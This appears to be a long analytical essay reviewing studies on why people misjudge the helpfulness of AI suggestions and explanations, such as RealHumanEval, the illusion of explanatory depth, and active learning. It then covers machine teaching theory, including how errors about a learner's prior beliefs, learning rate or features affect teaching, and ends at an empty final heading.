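In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether programmers' preferences, shown by accepting or ignoring an AI assistant's suggestions, matched how quickly they worked. The researchers gave 243 programmers, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some had no AI, some had a model that suggested code as they typed, and others could ask a model questions in a chat window. Afterwards, people rated the AI's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

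People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table shows times and ratings for the three models that the researchers tested in both forms, averaged over the two forms.

| Model | Change in time per task | Code suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
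| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |

CodeLlama-34b appeared to save programmers almost as much time as GPT-3.5, but they used its suggestions least and rated it lowest. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance.

The table doesn't fully support that conclusion. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure, so the rankings by preference and by speed differed only for the two CodeLlama models. In the chat version, people with the larger CodeLlama model were about 23% faster than people with the smaller one (uncertainty range 3% to 39%). But the differences in how often people accepted the two models' suggestions or copied their replies were not statistically significant. None of the models significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

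The programmers' comments help explain the low ratings of CodeLlama-34b. More than half of those who commented on its code suggestions complained that it missed the context, for example by suggesting code in the wrong programming language. In chat, it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two models. These complaints are reasonable, but task times included the waiting, and programmers using this model still tended to finish sooner than those using the smaller one.

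People also rated chat as significantly more helpful than suggestions that appeared as they typed, although they performed fairly similarly with the two. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested only in chat, got the highest rating, 6.9, but people did not work significantly faster with it than with GPT-3.5 in chat. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers added GPT-4o later and did not assign people to it at random.

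Whether programmers kept the suggestions they accepted matched their speed better than how often they accepted suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 stayed in the code more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, the only one of the three models that did not appear to save time.

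## Why a useful explanation is hard to recognise

Programmers who rated CodeLlama-34b poorly had real complaints about its slow replies and irrelevant suggestions, but they couldn't tell from these how much time the model had saved them. Many misleading ratings probably arise this way. People can't directly observe how useful an explanation is, so they judge what they can, such as how clear it is, how sure it makes them feel or how hard it makes them work.

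### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how things work in more depth than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they asked participants to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

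People may confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but only wants to know how to connect a phone to it. Similarly, an AI user who can follow an explanation of one output may mistakenly feel that she understands the system, and credit the explanation for that understanding.

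*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted the procedure to AI explanations. Participants acted as private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would default. Colours based on SHAP scores showed how much each detail raised or lowered the estimate. Participants could load more requests or invent a borrower and see the prediction. They then wrote down how the model worked and answered eight test questions about its predictions. Forty people did this on a video call with a researcher, and 107 did it online alone. The table shows their average ratings of their own understanding, from 1 to 7.

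| When they gave the rating | With a researcher | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test, before the results | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test results justified the fall. People with a researcher got 2.85 questions right on average and people online got 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. However, most of the overestimate was there before people saw any explanations. The online group had already rated their understanding at 4.33, and the explanations added only about 0.4.

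*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023) found that trying to explain one phenomenon can make people realise they understand an unrelated one less well than they thought. Part of the fall in people's ratings of their own understanding in such experiments may therefore be general caution. The illusion of understanding would mislead a developer who is comparing explanations only if it were stronger for some of them than for others, because raising all ratings equally would not change which explanation people prefer.

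### What easy explanations leave out

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation. Their 200 participants, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, saw models that predicted a person's risk of a disease. One kind of explanation ranked measurements, such as glucose, by their overall importance to the model. Another plotted how the prediction would change with two of the measurements. A third, the counterfactual explanation, gave a change that would alter the prediction, and a fourth showed the model's structure.

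For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the ranking showed which measurements mattered most but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the predicted risk. A participant who accepted that a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk was therefore inferring something the ranking did not show.

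Participants found the ranking and the plot easiest to understand. When the answer could be inferred from the explanation, they judged statements correctly 68% of the time with the ranking and 85% with the plot, compared with 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model structure. When the answer could not be inferred, participants did best with the counterfactual, but only 39% of them recognised that they couldn't infer it. With the ranking and the model structure, people who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't.

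Xuan and colleagues conclude that easier explanations are more misleading. Their evidence comes mainly from the counterfactual explanation. People also found the model structure hard to understand, but they were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the two easier explanations. Confusion could also account for the pattern, because someone who has no idea what a difficult explanation means may answer "cannot infer", and the study would count this as recognising its limits. Even so, the experiment used genuine, faithful AI explanations and shows how someone can understand an explanation's contents, rate it as easy and still form a false belief about the model.

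### Length and fluency

A longer explanation can make an answer seem more reliable even if the extra words don't help anyone check it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct after reading its explanation. The questions came from multiple-choice exams and trivia quizzes.

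The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. They took a right and a wrong answer at random and checked how often people had given the right one a higher probability of being correct. Guessing would score 50%. With the models' usual explanations, people scored 59% or 60%. The models also assigned probabilities to their answers. People couldn't see these probabilities, which scored 75% to 78%.

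In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations of different lengths. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest responses, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in the briefest responses, and more confident still with long explanations. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with the briefest responses.

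Both scores were low partly because of the design. The researchers varied whether an explanation expressed certainty or doubt regardless of how sure the model was, so anyone who believed the wording was following an irrelevant cue. The effect of length on confidence doesn't depend on that choice. If raters assume that an explanation helped them because it convinced them, they will favour longer ones. This is an inference, because the explanations came from real language models but people judged the answers and did not rate the explanations. Karvetski's finding that people rating forecasters' reasoning gave too much weight to length makes it more plausible.

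Fluency, the ease with which people take something in, can also mislead them about how much they have learned. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment with two versions of a five-minute video lecture. In one version, the lecturer spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. Viewers of that version expected to remember less than viewers of the fluent version did, but they remembered just as much. Language models write fluently about almost anything, so the fluency of their explanations is a poor guide to what a reader will gain.

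Explanations don't always make people more confident than other kinds of help do. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who saw a model's explanation of whether a claim was true were less confident in both their right and wrong judgements than people who saw retrieved passages. Even so, both groups were overconfident when they were wrong, with an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the experiment by Hong and Roth, where confidence rose much more than accuracy, the difficulty of predicting the model's answer varied greatly with the question. When a follow-up question changed an assumption in the original one, people predicted the answer correctly only 40% of the time, even after reading the model's explanation.

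### Effort mistaken for poor learning

An explanation that makes people think may teach them more but feel less helpful. The best-known evidence comes from physics classes at Harvard, where Deslauriers and colleagues randomly divided 149 students into two groups. In a class on static equilibrium, one group tried to solve each problem together before the instructor showed them the solution, while the other watched an instructor solve the same problems. In the next class, on fluids, the groups swapped methods. Both had the same handouts and saw the same solutions. At the end of each class, students rated how much they had learned and then took a 12-question test.

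Students in the active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test than students in lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student in an active class scored higher than about two-thirds of the lecture students but rated her learning lower than about 70% of them rated theirs. Of 17 students the researchers interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Deslauriers and colleagues argue that students took their struggle as a sign of poor learning.

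They also found that students who rated the instructor as effective felt they had learned more. Once the researchers controlled for these ratings, the type of class made no difference to how much students felt they had learned. The researchers treat the ratings as a measure of fluency because students said in interviews that they took effectiveness to mean clear, organised and smooth teaching. But students may rate an instructor as effective because they feel they have learned a lot, so this is weak evidence that fluency caused the feeling.

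In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial with a similar design, medical students instead felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that more advanced students may be better at judging their own learning. The Harvard pattern does appear in ordinary courses. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. However, this was not an experiment, so the classes may have differed in other ways.

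None of these studies involved AI, so they apply to AI explanations only by analogy. A hint that leaves the student to finish a problem is like the active class, and a complete worked answer is like the lecture. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested AI help directly with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and others without AI. All then took an exam without help.

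| | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI | Students' own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower | Did not think they had done worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same | Thought they had done better |

The ordinary chatbot made practice easier but left students less prepared, which they did not notice. Students with the hint-giving version did more of the work themselves, but they didn't underrate their results the way the Harvard students underrated their learning. They may have compared the chatbot with practising alone, which is harder still. Whether effort lowers people's ratings probably depends on the alternative they have in mind.

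### Flaws that appear only in use

A person who reads a plan can check whether its steps make sense but may not foresee where they will lead, as with the plan that sent people to the page for *John Carter*. Someone who rates the plan without using it does not encounter the problem.

A rater may also read an explanation more carefully than its users do. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In one case, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw it, 87% failed to follow it, although they had passed an ordinary attention check. In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the suggestion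 and explanation.

The 87% figure probably exaggerates how often people ignore explanations. The researchers put the instruction in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. They generally took about half as long when the AI agreed with them. Even without much reading, their accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one, although they could have done about as well by copying the AI, which was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

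A careful rater might rate a detailed explanation that ends with a warning higher than a short one that begins with the same warning. The short one may be more useful to users who read for only five seconds. The experiment did not compare ratings with results, so it shows only that raters and users may be responding to different parts of the same text.

### The missing comparison

A person who gets a hint can't see how she would have done without it, however closely she observes her own work. She may instead judge the hint by whether she succeeded, which favours hints on easy tasks. Suppose that 80% of people call a hint helpful after they succeed and 30% do so after they fail. On an easy problem, 90% of people succeed with or without the hint. On a hard one, the hint raises success from 20% to 50%. Then 75% of people would call the hint helpful on the easy problem and 55% on the hard one,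 although it raised success only on the hard one.

| | Success without hint | Success with hint | Usefulness | Call the hint helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 75% |
| Hard problem | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 55% |

The useless hint gets the better ratings. Asking people to compare two hints for the same problem would remove this difference in difficulty.

People may misjudge help even after trying both kinds on different tasks. By the end of their second class, the Harvard students had experienced both a lecture and an active class, yet they still rated the lecture higher. The students in Turkey knew how their practice and exam had gone, but they couldn't see how they would have done on the exam if they had practised without the chatbot.

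### When people judge better

Some of these errors are harder to correct than others, and people judge some things well. Mills and Keil (2004) report in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately than their understanding of how things work. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people who correctly understood what an explanation stated were more confident than people who misunderstood it. A rater may therefore judge well whether she can follow the steps of a plan, even if she can't foresee whether they will lead to the right answer.

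The wording of a question can reduce the illusion of explanatory depth. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* reports that people rate their understanding lower when the question is explicitly about mechanism. Instead of asking users whether they understand a model, a developer could ask how well they understand the way it combines a borrower's details. This would require no extra work, but the lower ratings may not separate useful explanations from useless ones any better.

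Writing an explanation also makes people rate their own understanding lower, but only if they put some work into it. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, ratings fell significantly after the writing task among people who had a researcher present and worked on it for about 11 minutes. The online participants took about seven minutes, and their ratings hardly changed. Taking the test made no significant difference to either group, but seeing the results did, and 67% of the online participants then lowered their rating. A developer who tests users before asking for ratings should therefore show them their scores first.

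Knowing the subject seems to help people judge how much they have learned. Among the Harvard students, those who knew more physics beforehand had a sense of their own learning that matched their test scores more closely. The evidence for this was only moderate, and poor performers can look like worse judges than they are, because someone who scores badly partly through bad luck will seem overconfident even if she judged her ability correctly. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that researchers still disagree about how much of non-experts' overconfidence comes from this effect.

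There is less evidence that people can learn to stop mistaking effort for failure. Deslauriers and colleagues describe a 20-minute talk, given near the start of a course, on why active learning can feel worse than it is. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their view of active learning's effectiveness had improved, and 75% said the talk had helped them feel more favourable towards it. But these are self-reports with no comparison group, and the students had also had a semester's practice with active learning. The researchers recommend an early exam so that students can see what they have learned.

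Developers can make a model's wording a better guide to its reliability. From their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues selected the explanations that sounded doubtful when the model was unsure and certain when it was sure. People who saw these were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw the usual explanations, but they did not answer the exam questions more accurately themselves. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. Most people lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer, so recognising a doubtful one helped them little.

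Feedback on performance does not provide the missing comparison, and it can make people rely even more on their own success. This may have happened in the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues.

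## Optimal teaching and what the teacher must know about the learner

It is hard to tell which hint or plan will help someone, partly because nobody knows exactly how that person will respond to it. Optimal teaching, also called machine teaching, is a mathematical theory that assumes the teacher does know how the learner responds to examples, as well as what the learner should end up believing. The teacher can then calculate the smallest set of examples that will work, called a teaching set, without anyone having to rate it. Researchers have used the theory to find out which gaps in a teacher's knowledge do the most harm and to test how well people choose examples for a learner.

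Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, assume only that the learner has a list of possible rules and adopts one that fits all the examples. The teacher's examples must therefore eliminate every rule except the right one. Suppose a learner knows that a patient is allergic to at most one of 20 foods. One example, a bad reaction to peanuts, teaches that the patient is allergic to peanuts and nothing else. It takes 20 examples, one for each food, to teach that the patient has no allergies. If the learner knew that the patient had exactly one allergy, a single example would always be enough. So the best lesson depends on both the fact to be taught and what the learner thinks is possible.

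### Teaching a cut-off

The standard illustration is a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1. Items below the cut-off are negative and the rest are positive, and the learner places the cut-off somewhere between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of locating it to within 0.001. A learner given random examples needs about 1,000, because the average gap between examples is inversely proportional to their number. A learner who can ask about any item needs about 10, because each answer halves the remaining range. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above. If the cut-off is 0.3, the teacher could give a negative example at 0.29 and a positive one at 0.31. Greater precision requires a closer pair but no more examples.

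The lesson still works if the learner measures the items on a different scale, as long as the scale keeps them in the same order. Suppose the learner's scale is the square of the teacher's, which squeezes low values together and spreads high ones apart. Items below the negative example are still negative and items above the positive one are still positive, so only the items between them are in doubt. A learner who puts the cut-off halfway between the two examples places it at 0.3002 on the teacher's scale instead of 0.3.

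Changing the order does much more damage. Suppose a teacher numbers ten melons from 1 (least ripe) to 10 (ripest), and melons 6 to 10 are ready to eat. She shows the learner that melon 5 is not ready and melon 6 is. But the learner thinks ripeness depends on size, and from smallest to largest the melons run 3, 8, 1, 5, 9, 6, 2, 10, 4, 7. The learner concludes that 3, 8, 1 and 5 are not ready and that 6, 2, 10, 4 and 7 are, which is wrong for melons 8, 2 and 4. More examples cannot solve the problem, because any cut-off based on size gets at least three melons wrong. The teacher could not discover the problem by inspecting her two examples.

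### The learner's method

Even a true example can teach the wrong thing if the teacher misunderstands how the learner uses it. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner who estimates the slope of a line through zero from one example, a pair of numbers *x* and *y*. A learner who fits the line exactly gets the right slope from any point on it. Another kind of learner, which uses a method called ridge regression, pulls its estimate towards zero:

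estimated slope = *xy* / (*x*² + λ)

Here λ sets the strength of the pull. If the true slope is 2 and λ is 0.5, the true example *x* = 1, *y* = 2 leads this learner to a slope of 1.33, while the false example *x* = 1, *y* = 3 leads it to exactly 2. Someone choosing the better example without knowing the learner's method would presumably pick the true one. Zhu and colleagues note that false examples may raise ethical questions in education. In this case a teacher could do nearly as well with the true example *x* = 10, *y* = 20, which gives a slope of 1.99.

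The general problem is to choose the examples that minimise

distance between the learner's conclusion and the target + *c* × number of examples

where *c* is the cost of each example. Cao and Tsang (2021), in *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching*, credit this general form to a 2015 paper by Zhu. The teacher has to predict the learner's conclusion for every possible set of examples, which is why this version of the theory requires her to know the learner's method.

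### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

No real teacher knows a student this well. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, worked out what happens when the teacher is wrong about one thing at a time. Their learner gives each possible rule a score, which falls whenever the rule gets an example wrong:

new score = initial score × (1 − η)^(number of examples the rule gets wrong)

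The learning rate η is between 0 and 1. If it is 1, one mistake eliminates a rule. If it is 0.5, each mistake halves the rule's score. The learner then picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its score.

The teacher wants the learner's expected error to be no more than a small number ε. She looks for the smallest set of examples for which

sum over all rules of (new score × error rate) ≤ ε × initial score of the right rule

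The right rule never gets an example wrong, so it keeps its initial score. Any set of examples that meets this condition reduces the expected error to ε or less.

Suppose the learner is considering only two rules. The correct rule starts with a score of 0.1, and the other, which is wrong on every example, starts with 0.9. If η is 0.5 and the teacher wants an error of at most 1%, she needs ten examples.

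A teacher who is wrong about the learner's prior beliefs, meaning the initial scores, loses little. If her estimate of each score is at most a fraction δ₁ too low or δ₂ too high, then

learner's error ≤ ε(1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁)

If both are 0.2, the error is at most 1.5ε. Even if the teacher in the example thought that the two rules started with equal scores, she would show seven examples and leave the learner with an error of 6.6%. Misjudging how common a misconception is does limited damage because the initial scores enter the calculation only once. But the theorem guarantees nothing if the teacher has never thought of the misconception and so gives no score to a rule that the learner believes, because δ₁ is then 1 and the bound becomes infinite.

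Mistakes about the learning rate are more dangerous because they compound with every example. The table shows what happens to the same learner, whose true rate is 0.5, when the teacher assumes other rates.

| Rate the teacher assumes | Examples shown | Learner's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | under 0.001% |
| 0.5 (correct) | 10 | 0.9% |
| 0.6 | 8 | 3.4% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 53% |

A teacher who underestimates the rate wastes the learner's time, and one who overestimates it stops too soon. Devidze and colleagues prove that for any overestimate, however small, some learner will still be wrong about half the time. When the overestimate is small, that learner must start with an extremely strong preference for the wrong rule. If the teacher assumes 0.6 instead of 0.5 and aims for an error of 0.1%, the proof requires a learner who initially favours the wrong rule by about two billion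 to one. The last row shows that large overestimates can do as much harm to ordinary learners.

Devidze and colleagues found in simulations that the teacher's main problem was stopping at the wrong time rather than choosing the wrong examples. They suggest that the teacher check the learner's progress during the lesson and stop when the learner has actually learned. Measuring results this way can make up for much of what the teacher doesn't know about the learner.

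### Errors about features

The teacher may also be wrong about how the learner sees the items. Devidze and colleagues describe each item by a set of numerical features, so that it has a position on a map. The teacher's map differs slightly from the learner's. They prove that

learner's error ≤ (ε*Q*ₘₐₓ + *r*) / (*Q*\*(1 − η)^(λ*d*))

(λ has a new meaning here.)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε | The error the teacher is aiming for |
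| *Q*ₘₐₓ | The highest initial score of any rule |
| *Q*\* | The initial score of the right rule |
| *r* | The most by which the teacher misjudges any rule's error rate |
| *d* | The greatest distance between an item's positions on the two maps |
| λ | How sensitive labels are to position: moving the examples by *d* changes at most λ*d* of the labels any rule gives them |

The numerator grows if the teacher misjudges how good the rules are. The denominator shrinks if the learner initially gave the right rule a low probability. It also shrinks if the learner and teacher place some examples on opposite sides of a rule's boundary, because the learner then penalises different rules from the ones the teacher intended. When η is 0.5, each example that could switch sides doubles the bound.

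Small errors about features are therefore tolerable when the data are smooth, meaning that λ is low. Shifting every item slightly changes few labels unless many items lie near a boundary. The melon learner's problem was different, because ordering melons by size instead of ripeness moves some of them from one end of the scale to the other.

Devidze and colleagues tested these results with simulated learners on the task of telling moths from butterflies, using 160 labelled images and 67 possible rules. All the rules started with equal scores, the learning rate was 0.5 and the target error was 0.1%. The researchers made the teacher wrong about one thing at a time and averaged the results over ten runs. Teaching still worked well when the teacher misjudged the initial scores by up to 80%, had labels for only half the images, or had a slightly wrong position for every image. Teaching failed when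 the teacher overestimated the learning rate, and the teaching sets could become very large when the teacher underestimated it.

For errors about features, the simulation is more reassuring than the theorem. The theorem's bound divides *r* by the right rule's starting score, which was only 1/67, so *r* is multiplied by 67. If a single misplaced image changes one rule's error rate by 1/160, the bound is already above 40%. But the simulated learners followed the teacher's model in every respect except the one under test, while real students also forget, lose interest and think of rules that aren't on the list.

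### How well people choose examples

Someone who chooses examples for a learner has to judge what will help that learner, much as a rater does when comparing hints. When the learner is a machine, researchers can calculate the best lesson and see how close people's lessons come to it.

Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, asked 24 people to teach a robot what counts as a "house", defined as a pink triangle on top of a square. The colour of the square and the size of both pieces didn't matter. The best lesson has five examples: a house, a second house that differs from the first in every irrelevant feature, and three non-houses that each differ from a house in one relevant feature. Only six people gave the robot enough information to identify the rule exactly, and they used about 11 examples on average. Another eight stopped when the robot could classify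 everything correctly but had not identified the rule.

In a second experiment, 20 people taught a simulated version of the robot, then taught it another concept with new instructions. Ten were asked to use as few examples as possible, which did not lead them to choose better ones. The other ten had the best strategy explained to them. Their robot learned faster over the first five examples than the other group's, but only one person taught the concept in five. Most managed the positive examples but then had trouble with the negative ones. They often changed a feature they had already changed, which gave the robot no new information.

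In a larger study of guidance for teachers, *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014), 160 people taught a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face, such as an angry one. Half received step-by-step instructions based on the best teaching strategy.

| | No guidance | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the rule exactly | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Taught it with the fewest possible examples | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
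| Robot's accuracy after that number of examples | 39% | 82% |

The robot answered only when it was certain. Otherwise it said it was not sure, which counted as a failure, so the accuracy figures are a strict measure of the teaching. Guidance more than doubled the number of people who succeeded, but nearly half of those who received it still failed. Of the people with guidance, 57 said they had no problems with it but only 17 followed it perfectly, so at least 40 made mistakes without reporting any difficulty. Cakmak and Thomaz conclude that some had not noticed their mistakes. A developer who asked only whether the instructions were easy to follow would have missed these mistakes.

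These results don't prove that people are poor teachers in general, because, as Cakmak and Thomaz point out, the lessons people gave may have been good ones for a different learner. They describe an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which people taught a cut-off like the one in the standard illustration. Most people started at the two ends of the scale and worked inwards, and nobody began with examples close to the cut-off. Khan and colleagues suggest this is because people think of items as having many features, not just a position on one scale. If the learner doesn't yet know which feature matters, two extreme examples may be more informative than two that are nearly alike. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) write in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* that there is also evidence that people can teach simple concepts to other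 people nearly as well as possible.

Chuang and colleagues tested what people assume about a learner by having 791 people train simulated dogs with rewards and punishments. The dogs differed in how quickly they learned and how much weight they gave to future rewards. Each dog started next to its home, at the end of a row of four tiles, and had to learn to go home from every tile, so the trainer first had to drive it away from home. The researchers calculated that an ideal trainer would need 11 steps on average with every type of dog. People did best with dogs that responded strongly to the latest reward and ignored future ones, but they succeeded only about half the time and took about 21 steps. With dogs that gave future rewards a lot of weight, they succeeded less than a quarter of the time.

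Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect learners to be predictable and to respond immediately. The comparison may exaggerate these expectations. The proof that all the dogs are equally easy to train allows rewards of any size, but people could only give rewards between −1 and 1, and some dogs may have been harder for any trainer under that limit. Letting people preview how a reward would change the dog's preferences did not significantly raise their success rate, although those who succeeded needed slightly fewer steps.

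People can also misjudge which features the learner uses, even after being told. In another of their 2014 experiments, Cakmak and Thomaz asked 40 people to teach a simulated robot to tell polar bears from other animals in photographs. The researchers explained that the robot analysed only the colours in each picture and their distribution, and they advised half of the participants to choose pictures that were easy to confuse. These people picked more photographs of other animals in the snow, which were hard for the robot, and it learned faster at first. But they also often picked one picture of a panda. The choice made sense to a person because pandas are bears too, but by the robot's measure of colour the picture was not at all close to a polar bear.

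## When teacher and learner represent the task differently

The people who used a panda to teach a robot about polar bears chose it because of a feature that the robot didn't represent. A teacher's small errors about which features a learner uses usually do little harm, but if the learner lacks a feature that the teacher relies on, even a perfect demonstration can be misleading.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, worked out how much a learner can lose when it copies a teacher who represents the task differently. In one of their examples, a person teaching a self-driving car responds to what events on the road mean, while the car has only cameras and distance sensors.

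In their model, the teacher demonstrates a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Every situation has features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

reward = *w*₁ × feature 1 + *w*₂ × feature 2 + …

The teacher knows all the features and weights. The learner has a linear view of the features, meaning it observes only some of them or certain weighted sums of them. It copies the teacher by finding a policy that produces the same totals of what it observes, with later steps counting for less.

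### Teaching risk

Teaching risk measures how much of the reward depends on things the learner can't observe. Haug and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which makes them an arrow of length 1. Some changes in the features make no difference to anything the learner observes. These are the directions it cannot see, and

teaching risk = length of the weight arrow's projection onto the directions the learner cannot see

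If the learner observes only some features, the risk is the square root of the sum of the squared weights of the features it misses. The risk ranges from 0, when the learner sees every feature that affects the reward, to 1, when it sees none of them.

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of five cells. A robot starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at every step. From left to right, the cells have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Each feature records whether the robot is in a particular cell. Dividing the rewards by √2.5, the square root of the sum of their squares, gives feature weights of about −0.63, −0.32, 0, 0.32 and 0.63.

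| Cells the robot can recognise | Teaching risk |
|---|---|
| Middle only | 1 |
| Middle and one cell next to it | 0.95 |
| Middle and one end | 0.77 |
| Middle and both ends | 0.45 |
| All five | 0 |

The middle cell has no reward, so recognising it does not lower the risk. The end cells matter most because they have the largest weights.

### Why the best demonstration can be the wrong one

The best policy is to go right as fast as possible and then move back and forth between cells 4 and 5. If the teacher demonstrates this to a robot that recognises only the middle cell, the robot can tell how often she visits the middle but not which side she goes to afterwards. Going left and moving between cells 1 and 2 would produce the same number of visits, so the robot may match everything it can detect in her demonstration and still end up with the worst rewards in the row.

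The teacher could instead demonstrate a worse policy of going to the middle and then moving between cells 3 and 4. The robot might confuse this with moving between cells 2 and 3, which is a less serious mistake. The table shows the average reward per step once the robot has settled into its pattern.

| Demonstration | If the robot picks the right side | If it picks the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | +0.75 | −0.75 |
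| Lesser policy | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Haug and colleagues call the lesser policy the better one to teach in the worst case, but it is not better on average. If the robot is equally likely to pick either side, its expected reward is zero with both demonstrations. If it has even a slight tendency to go right, the best policy gives the higher expected reward. Demonstrating the lesser policy therefore protects against the worst outcome, which makes sense for a self-driving car but perhaps not for a student who can try again.

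### How much the learner can lose

Haug and colleagues prove a limit on the difference between the teacher's true performance and the learner's:

performance gap < ε / σ + ρ*D*

Here ρ is the teaching risk, and ε is an upper limit on the difference between the learner's and the teacher's totals for the features the learner observes. *D* is the largest possible distance between the feature totals of any two policies. The term σ accounts for the scale of the learner's observations, because sensors that shrink real differences can make a large mismatch in the world look small.

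When the learner copies the teacher exactly, the first term is zero and the gap is at most ρ times the distance between the two policies' feature totals. The robot that goes left instead of right in the row of cells comes close to this limit. If each step counts 10% less than the one before, the limit is 8.3 and the gap is 7.8.

The limit can also be far too pessimistic. A robot that recognises the middle and the right-hand end has a risk of 0.77, but it will copy the best policy without loss, because no other policy visits the end cell as often. In simulations on larger grids, Haug and colleagues found that learners with high teaching risk often did well, though their results varied more than those of learners with low risk. A high risk is therefore better taken to mean that copying may fail than that it will.

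### Why the best policy may not look best

Teaching risk also affects how the learner would judge a policy. Haug and colleagues prove that if the risk is above zero, the best policy looks suboptimal under every reward that the learner can express in terms of what it observes, except the trivial reward that gives everything a value of zero. This is because the best policy gives up a little of something the learner can see to gain more of something it can't, and the learner notices only the loss.

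The robot that recognises only the middle cell illustrates this. If it rates the middle as good, the best policy looks poor because the policy leaves the middle and never returns. If it rates the middle as bad, the best policy still looks flawed, because a robot starting on the left has to cross the middle when it could have stayed where it was.

The proof assumes that the set of all possible feature totals has a smooth surface, like a ball. With a limited number of cells and moves, the set instead has flat faces and corners, and a policy at a corner can be the best one for many different rewards. For example, a robot that recognises the right-hand end and treats only that cell as good will correctly judge the best policy to be best, despite a risk of 0.77. In worlds like this one, the proposition therefore describes a tendency that can have exceptions.

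A second theorem limits how bad the best policy has to look to the learner. Under at least one reward that the learner can express, the best policy falls short of the policy that looks best by at most an amount proportional to ρ / √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the risk. This factor is 0.5 when ρ is 0.45 and about 1.2 when ρ is 0.77, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. But the learner may hold a different reward, for which the theorem doesn't guarantee this bound.

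### From robots to raters

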